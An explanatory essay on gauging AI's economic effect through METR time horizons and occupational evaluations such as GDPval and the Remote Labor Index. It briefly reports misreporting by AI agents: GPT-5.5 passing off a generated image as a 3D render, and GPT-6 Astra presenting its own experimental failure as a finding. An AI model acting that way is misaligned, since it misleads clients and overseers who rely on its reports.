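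Developers could test part of this disagreement before release by placing an agent in a mock company with unfamiliar software and incomplete instructions, and recording how much human help it needed before it became useful. The test would not show how regulators would act, but it would indicate the speed of adoption better than another accuracy score. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They consider such capabilities necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient.

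### From output to an advantage over rivals

Suppose now that every earlier step has succeeded, and AI really does cut a firm's costs. Several firms make the same product at a cost of 100 per unit, including a normal return for their investors, and competition keeps the price at 100. AI lowers the cost to 80. The firm's profit then depends on who else has the model:

| Who has the model | Price | The firm's extra profit per unit | Customers' saving per unit |
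|---|---|---|---|
| This firm only | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Every firm | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Every firm except this one | 80 | −20 | 20 |

A firm with sole access to the model can still charge 100 and keep the difference. If every firm has the model, they compete for customers by cutting prices until the price reaches 80. A controlled trial inside the firm would correctly measure a saving of 20 in both cases, but the firm's profit also depends on other firms that took no part in the trial. The biology trials could avoid this interference.

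The bottom row shows why firms may rush to adopt a model that makes none of them richer. Any firm that holds out loses 20 on each unit it sells, so it has to adopt to stay where it was. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar arms races in legal services and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, neither is more likely to win, and the judge has more to read. In these contests even the customers may gain nothing, because each side uses its extra output to compete with the other. The same can happen between states if each uses AI to improve its weapons or intelligence work and the balance between them stays the same.

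Real markets fall between the rows. Where there are only a few competitors, they may keep part of the saving. The company that supplies the model may also take a share. If only one developer offers such a model, it can charge firms almost 20 per unit for access. With an open-weight model, any company with suitable hardware can offer the same service, so the fee should fall towards the cost of the computing. Publishing the weights would then move much of the gain from the developer to the firms that use the model, and competition would push those firms to pass it on to their customers. The gain on the task and the model's score in a pre-release evaluation would be the same in all these cases.

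How long an advantage lasts depends on how quickly rivals get an equally good model and how quickly each company reorganises to use it. If an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around a model, and its rivals get an equally good one after six months, early access gives it little advantage. The winner will probably be whichever company reorganises fastest, or already has the best data and the most customers. With open weights, all of them can get the model on the same day, so these differences matter even more. A firm can also give its lead away. Henry Ford openly promoted the engineering details of his assembly lines, and David and Wright describe how the layout spread rapidly to other factories in the 1920s.

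## Task time horizons as a proxy

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which an evaluator predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR developed the measure, and its chart of horizons over time has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. A horizon measures capability, which is only the first step toward economic or strategic advantage. A longer horizon can easily be mistaken for a measure of more labour replaced, because evaluators can calculate it before release and employers already think of work in hours.

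### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

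Next, the model attempts the same tasks. METR gives it tools and a program that manages its work, and runs it on each task about six to eight times. Software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That is short enough to fit into a release schedule. Models usually finish several times faster than people, but their speed isn't part of the calculation, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

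METR then fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human and *p* is the predicted chance of success. Fitting sets the other two numbers, *h* and *b*, to match the passes and fails as closely as possible. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%. The slope, *b*, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

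A model that succeeds 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Setting *p* to 80% therefore gives:

80% horizon = *h* / 2^(1.386 / *b*)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. The log-odds of 80% success are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. That is a factor of about 5, which puts the 80% horizon at about 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The table applies the same slope to a second model with twice the horizon.

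| Human time for the task | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 86% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 35% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon length, 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This split helps an employer who can tell in advance which tasks the model always fails.

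An employer also can't use the curve to predict when during a long task the model is likely to go wrong. If a model had a constant risk of failing per hour, its record on short tasks would predict its progress through long ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed METR's individual runs and found no evidence that this risk falls as a task goes on. But the result depends on the start of a long task behaving like a complete short task, and that assumption failed in a controlled experiment.

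### From four minutes to a working week

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They tested 12 models released since 2019 on 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had grown exponentially. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the paper came out.

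Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours, and Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative.

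The task suite had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only a handful of the 228 tasks took people more than 16 hours, and none took more than 30. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so a few results there determine the estimate. When METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

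On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer tasks. According to The Information, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the historical rate.

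The update also tested work that calls for judgement, at which the models were weaker. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

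A computer can check the results of almost all of METR's original tasks, and developers train models heavily on work of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the ones that succeed. This is far easier when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

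### Why the trend is firmer than the level

Statisticians and bloggers have reanalysed METR's data many times, and the growth in time horizons remained exponential in every check described here. The horizon of a particular model is much less certain.

In December 2025, the blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that a year of headlines about AI progress had depended on 14 tasks, the only ones in the suite that took people between one and four hours. The task topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which developers train for anyway. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. shash42 also suggested that METR's use of a logistic curve almost guaranteed an exponential trend. In reply, a METR employee fitted a different curve and still found exponential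 growth, because METR had spread its tasks evenly across doublings of length and models' raw scores on them were rising steadily. The objection about topics is harder to answer, because fitting a different curve can't correct for a narrow choice of tasks.

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry examined the main sources of error in time horizon estimates. He considered the choice of tasks the most important, often changing an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

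He also found that the curve's shape can lower a model's 50% horizon even when its results strictly improve. When he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently and reach 50% later. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

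Nguyen and Fithian questioned the use of human time as a measure of task difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to 26 models and all 228 tasks, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula did. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

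Nguyen and Fithian's analysis doesn't challenge the exponential trend, and their correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For today's models, the concern is extrapolation, because the two researchers see no reason to assume that tasks lasting weeks will follow the pattern of tasks lasting hours. If difficulty barely increases with length over some range of longer tasks, horizons could rise sharply while ability improves only slightly. If difficulty increases steeply, horizons could barely grow despite real progress.

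In a third check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons are all too long or all too short by a factor of 2.3.

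Such an error doesn't change the trend, because it affects all the models alike. Suppose three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, but METR's testers were unusually slow and the true figures are smaller by a factor of 2.3. The horizons are then about 26, 52 and 104 minutes, and each is still double the last. At the current pace of growth, a factor of 2.3 is just over four months of progress, which hardly affects a ten-year forecast but matters a great deal to an employer who wants to know whether a model can handle a two-day job.

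Some known errors partly cancel out. METR ignores people who failed a task, though they would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction for noise in the human times lowers the horizons of the best models by perhaps 30%, though this estimate is very uncertain. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which could distort the trend itself. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

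Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than a single model's horizon. A government considering an open-weight release could compare the model's horizon with those of models already available, since slow or fast human testers would affect both sides equally. This comparison is weak when both models are near the ceiling of the task suite. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for a set of mathematical puzzles and notes that they depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks. Horizons from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

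### What an hour on the benchmark is worth

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are skilled but new to the project, much like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on the same software for three years might finish in two hours what takes a newcomer eight. A 16-hour horizon may therefore represent only a few hours of work for a firm's experienced staff.

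The tasks are also unusually tidy. Each comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and none requires negotiating with a colleague or working out what a client wants. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that the next engineer has to rewrite it. In the insurance example from the previous section, the person checking the claims does this extra work.

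METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of its difficulty for AI at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time had little relationship to AI success on video understanding, and later work that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time also predicts difficulty poorly on freelance projects.

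A longer horizon also doesn't mean a larger quantity of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much paid work also consists of short, separate tasks. If each insurance claim takes an hour, the insurer has no 32-hour tasks to give a model, so a model that can do them takes on no new kind of work. It does handle the existing claims more reliably. In the table above, doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours cuts failures on one-hour tasks from about 8% to 5%. That could be valuable if it let the insurer check fewer claims, but few people would guess this benefit from the doubled horizon alone.

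Small differences in test scores can also look much larger when expressed as time horizons. A commenter on shash42's post noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and OpenAI's o3 about 66%. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. Both ways of presenting the results are valid, but it would be hard to argue that a programmer who scored 75% was three times as productive as one who scored 66%.

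### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

The best available test of whether the benchmark predicts performance on real work comes from inside AI companies, where researchers give agents their own tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, uses an AI classifier to read records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have taken over each task, and judge whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

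In newer figures that OpenAI published on November 18, agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

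In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared internal results at OpenAI and Google with time horizons derived from benchmarks. He concluded that at 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He took the company figures from OpenAI's November publication and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but those compare the companies' results with an estimate for the best model in existence at the time. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare benchmark and internal results for the same model.

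Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against more than 6 hours on the benchmark. The 12-minute horizon is compatible with agents finishing nearly half of all tasks that take two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On a logistic curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.4 each time task length doubles, and the success rate reaches 50% at a little over two hours.

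The choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success corresponds to about 33 hours at 50%, roughly 15 times the other horizon of just over two hours. This rough calculation, which uses an assumed slope, suggests that the headline ratio would fall by half or more at 50%, the success level METR usually reports, but would still be very large.

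The exact ratios are doubtful for two other reasons. For the benchmark side, Naam used estimates converted from a different measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than METR's own measurements, and the conversion adds error, especially above METR's old ceiling. The two sides may also count human hours differently, because METR times newcomers while OpenAI's classifier may estimate hours for an experienced researcher. The same work could then count as eight hours on METR's scale and two on OpenAI's, producing a fourfold gap with no difference in what the model can do.

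Impossible tasks may matter even more, and Naam lists them among the objections he has received. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, such as a software fix for a bug that is really a hardware fault. Suppose 15% of the tasks delegated to the model with the 16-hour horizon are impossible for anyone. Its 50% horizon falls to about 10.6 hours, but its 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, because it now has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for a fivefold gap at 80%.

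Other biases would mean the real gap is larger than it appears. If a researcher steps in before an agent succeeds, the agent has had help that METR's tests don't allow. Researchers also learn what agents are good at and may keep the least suitable work for themselves, which would raise the internal success rate.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. That inference is weaker, because OpenAI's September publication describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improve. If researchers move on to harder requests once easier ones become routine, measured success will lag behind ability even among tasks of similar length.

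Together, these objections could shrink a ratio of 33 to single figures. They are unlikely to eliminate the gap, because METR's own experiments with messier tasks and stricter grading also suggest one, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do less well on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. A horizon of one working week therefore probably means that the model can often do a week of well-specified programming for which someone has written a test, and perhaps a few hours of the work that a researcher would hand to a colleague.

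Internal horizons could also be useful before release, because a developer can measure them during internal deployment. They include the untidy requests and half-explained context that METR's tasks leave out, and a developer could publish them next to the benchmark figure. But outsiders would have to rely on the developer's own classifier and its willingness to share the results. Anthropic has not released comparable detail, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Internal horizons cover only one unusual workplace, where the users are AI experts and some spend thousands of dollars a day on agents, so an insurer would learn more from a test built on insurers' work.

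## Occupational task evaluations as a proxy

Occupational task evaluations test models on work from real occupations, such as preparing a sales quote or a floor plan. Graders usually compare the model's work with a professional's. These tests cover far more of the economy than software benchmarks do. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of benchmarking effort goes into subjects like mathematics and coding, although the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs. Developers can run the tests before release, and a score of 74% against human experts seems to measure labour substitution directly.

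Four of the tests show how much results depend on a test's design. OpenAI built GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI. EconEvals is the academic suite that produced the simulated time savings described earlier. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work.

### Where the tasks come from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, any files needed and a finished deliverable, and the tasks take a professional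 about seven hours on average. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients had already paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, cover 23 fields, and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took the freelancer 60 hours. The median project took 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raise the average to 29. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index includes only projects whose results a judge can assess by looking or listening. It therefore contains a lot of design, video and audio, and little of the paperwork done in most offices.

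Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose a test's fields by their share of GDP, because AI affects some fields much more than others. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it would be a poor guide to labour substitution, because fields such as chip design employ few people.

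EconEvals covers all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do, while GDPval covers fewer than 5% of them. To build EconEvals, Wan and colleagues began with 4.5 million real conversations between people and chatbots, but found enough suitable questions for only 7% of the database's work activities. They used one language model to write the remaining questions and another to check them. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, but concede that GDPval's tasks are better and closer to what workers deliver.

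In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background themselves and use the right tools. Tasks from one small research organisation can't represent the economy, but Epoch's staff know what standard they would expect from a colleague.

### Who grades the work

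GDPval's main results come from 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. An expert in the occupation reads the request, looks at two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranks them, which takes over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine of these comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. Grading a model therefore takes at least 2,000 hours of expert time, but 100 graders could finish in about a week, so a developer could do this before a release.

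The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. This doesn't seem to have helped OpenAI, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Disagreement between the experts is a bigger problem, as they gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version. An average over hundreds of comparisons is fairly stable, but a single verdict is weak evidence about whether a particular customer would be satisfied.

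Judges for the Remote Labor Index take the position of a reasonable client and decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Because this is slow, the index's developers also tried an automated judge. It was a language model that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. They tuned it on four earlier models, for which the human judges' combined acceptance rate was 3.3%, and then applied it to two new ones. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results:

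| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables illustrates the difficulty. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model and faked the picture with an image generator. A judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using such software.

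The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so its scores, like time horizons, are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much work a model can do. But the judge failed on new models after being tuned on old ones, so it may fail on the unreleased models that developers need to test.

EconEvals uses language models as judges throughout. They compare each answer with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, so a high score means that a model beats o3-mini, a much easier standard to meet than an employer's. The scores still agree moderately well with GDPval's for the same occupations, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

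### The latest scores

When OpenAI published GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) by February 2026.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower and rose faster. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July 2026, but on only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety now lists Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

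Better testing conditions explain some of this rise. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the developers extended the time limit and added software, so most of the later improvement probably came from better models and perhaps the second agent.

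Spending per attempt also matters. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models in that round could spend $50. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), more than the $600 clients paid freelancers on average. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360. Neither figure includes paying someone to check which deliverables are acceptable.

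In tests at Epoch AI, the work of the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee. Hong (2026) then tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

The simulation in EconEvals estimates time savings step by step, so its estimates are more conservative than those from the usual method, which compares each task with a list of things AI can do. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the usual method predicted time savings of 80% to 100%, while the simulation predicted at most 25% because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system can't update the waiting list. The usual method predicted that workers in 69% of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their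 tasks, compared with 47% of occupations in the simulation.

| Test | Work tested | Meaning of the score | Best or main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks written by experts in 44 occupations | Comparisons with an expert that the model wins or ties | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer did them | 41.3% (November 2026) |
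| EconEvals | Simulated tasks across US occupations | Occupations where a chatbot could save substantial time on at least half of tasks | 47% (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's own work | Requirements for employees that the model meets | 65% (October 2026) |

### Why similar tests give such different numbers

A model can score much higher on one occupational evaluation than on another. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra met 65% of Epoch's requirements and completed 20.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

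Partial credit explains much of the second gap. Suppose a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a project's ten requirements. It will meet 65% of them on average, but all ten only about 1% of the time. In practice, failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a model can still earn a respectable average while finishing very few projects. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, found a similar pattern when they tested the model Kimi K2.5 on simulated office work. The model usually followed the right sequence of steps, averaging 4.1 out of 5, but got only about 60% of the individual software commands right.

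The same arithmetic could help explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index have jumped. If each project has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 84% of the time finishes about 18% of projects, and one that meets each 92% of the time finishes about 43%. This gap is close to the one between Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2.

The kind of work also differs. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, often delivered as documents or spreadsheets, while the freelance projects require video editing, music and 3D design, which models do worse at. The projects are also longer, but that probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, because the Center for AI Safety found that success within the index did not fall as projects got longer, though models did do worse on longer GDPval tasks.

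Tests also differ in how much a model has to work out for itself. GDPval's requests include nearly everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5's performance fell. In APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, the model must also find the useful files among unrelated ones. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026, although the tasks take experts only two hours on average. But the test's developers had also refined the tasks to make them hard for models, so the unrelated files may explain only part of the low score.

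Somerstep and colleagues attribute the conflict between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly to the use of custom tasks. That seems right, and it means neither score measures the share of all remote work that AI can do. The 47% from EconEvals measures something different, because it rests on the assumption that a worker still does the task, with a chatbot's help.

### What a 50% win rate is worth

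Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons with experts on GDPval. It may seem that a firm could give the model half the work and employ half as many people, but, as with the insurance claims earlier, someone has to check each deliverable and redo the unsatisfactory ones. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the average time this takes:

average time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert needs to review its work, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time an expert needs to do the task alone. In their data, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, so *M* is about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 50%, the average time is:

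4.5 + 109 + 0.5 × 404 = 315.5 minutes

That is 22% less than 404 minutes, or a speed-up of 1.28. About eight people could do the work of ten, but they would all need to be expert enough to recognise a bad deliverable. Below the break-even win rate of 28%, reviewing the model's work takes more time than the good deliverables save. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so by this formula it would have slowed experts down.

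The result depends heavily on which deliverables the firm rejects. The example so far assumes that the firm redoes every deliverable that is worse than an expert's. But experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the firm redoes only the bad and catastrophic ones, it redoes 14.5% of all tasks instead of 50%.

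| How the firm uses the model | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 404 minutes | 1 |
| Reviews everything, redoes whatever is worse than an expert's work | 316 minutes | 1.3 |
| Reviews everything, redoes only what is unusable | 172 minutes | 2.3 |
| Reviews everything, and the model always wins | 114 minutes | 3.6 |
| Uses everything without review | 4.5 minutes | 90 |

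Even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times as fast if someone still reviewed everything. A firm would get the 90-fold speed-up only if it stopped checking. The experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, for example for giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. At a 50% win rate, that is 1.5% of all deliverables, so a model replacing one worker who does one task a day would cause three or four catastrophes a year. Some firms could accept that if a catastrophe meant one angry customer, but a hospital could not. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so a firm would need the current rate for its own kind of work.

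Review time is the least certain number in the example. The 109 minutes comes from graders who also had a human's version to compare, which an employer would not have. If a review took 30 minutes, the speed-up at a 50% win rate would be 1.7. If it took more than about three and a quarter hours, the firm would do better without the model. The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a person's work. If that also took 109 minutes, the speed-up would rise from 1.28 to about 1.4. Users may also get faster with practice as they learn what to look for and how to word a request.

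A firm could also ask the model to try again after each failure. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the average time would fall to 227 minutes, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But a model that has failed once is often more likely to fail again on the same task, so the actual speed-up would probably be smaller.

### Deliverables and jobs

The best argument for these tests is that they give results early. Patwardhan and colleagues say that testing capabilities directly, instead of waiting for statistics on adoption and growth, lets them "assess economic relevance ahead of widespread adoption". Other pre-release evaluations provide little evidence about insurance or sales.

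Some evidence also suggests that good results on a task lead people to use models for it. Epoch AI's test used to include making a basic chart. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. This is only one case, at an organisation of AI specialists that wrote the test. Removing tasks once models can do them also makes Epoch's average score understate progress.

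EconEvals provides broader but mixed evidence. It found little use of Claude for 79% of the 7,159 tasks with large predicted savings. The other 21% did see use. O\*NET lists about 18,800 tasks, which implies that only around 5% of the tasks without large predicted savings saw use. Predicted savings therefore seem to indicate reasonably well where people use AI, but not how much they use it. The predictions and the usage data also date from about the same time, so the comparison does not show that the measure can forecast anything. EconEvals leaves to future work whether its measures predict employment, wages or productivity.

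The main objection is that a job involves more than producing deliverables. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The investigation supervisor in the earlier example gets two field reports and clear instructions. On the job, the supervisor might also decide which claims deserve an investigation, question an investigator whose account is inconsistent, and defend the conclusion to the insurer. If writing reports takes half of the supervisor's time, writing them 1.28 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.12 times as fast.

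Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores would change how people do these jobs without fully automating them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do. This is plausible for models that can produce a document but can't find out who needs it or why. It's less convincing as a permanent limit, because models might also learn to plan and check. Epoch's test is the only one of the four that gives much evidence on this. In one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made this mistake would need close supervision, even if the report was well written.

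Working with a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Somerstep and colleagues added a user, simulated by a language model, who could answer questions and give directions, Kimi K2.5 completed more of the workflow but also made more errors in its software commands and more claims that its sources did not support. A human expert might have caught more of these mistakes.

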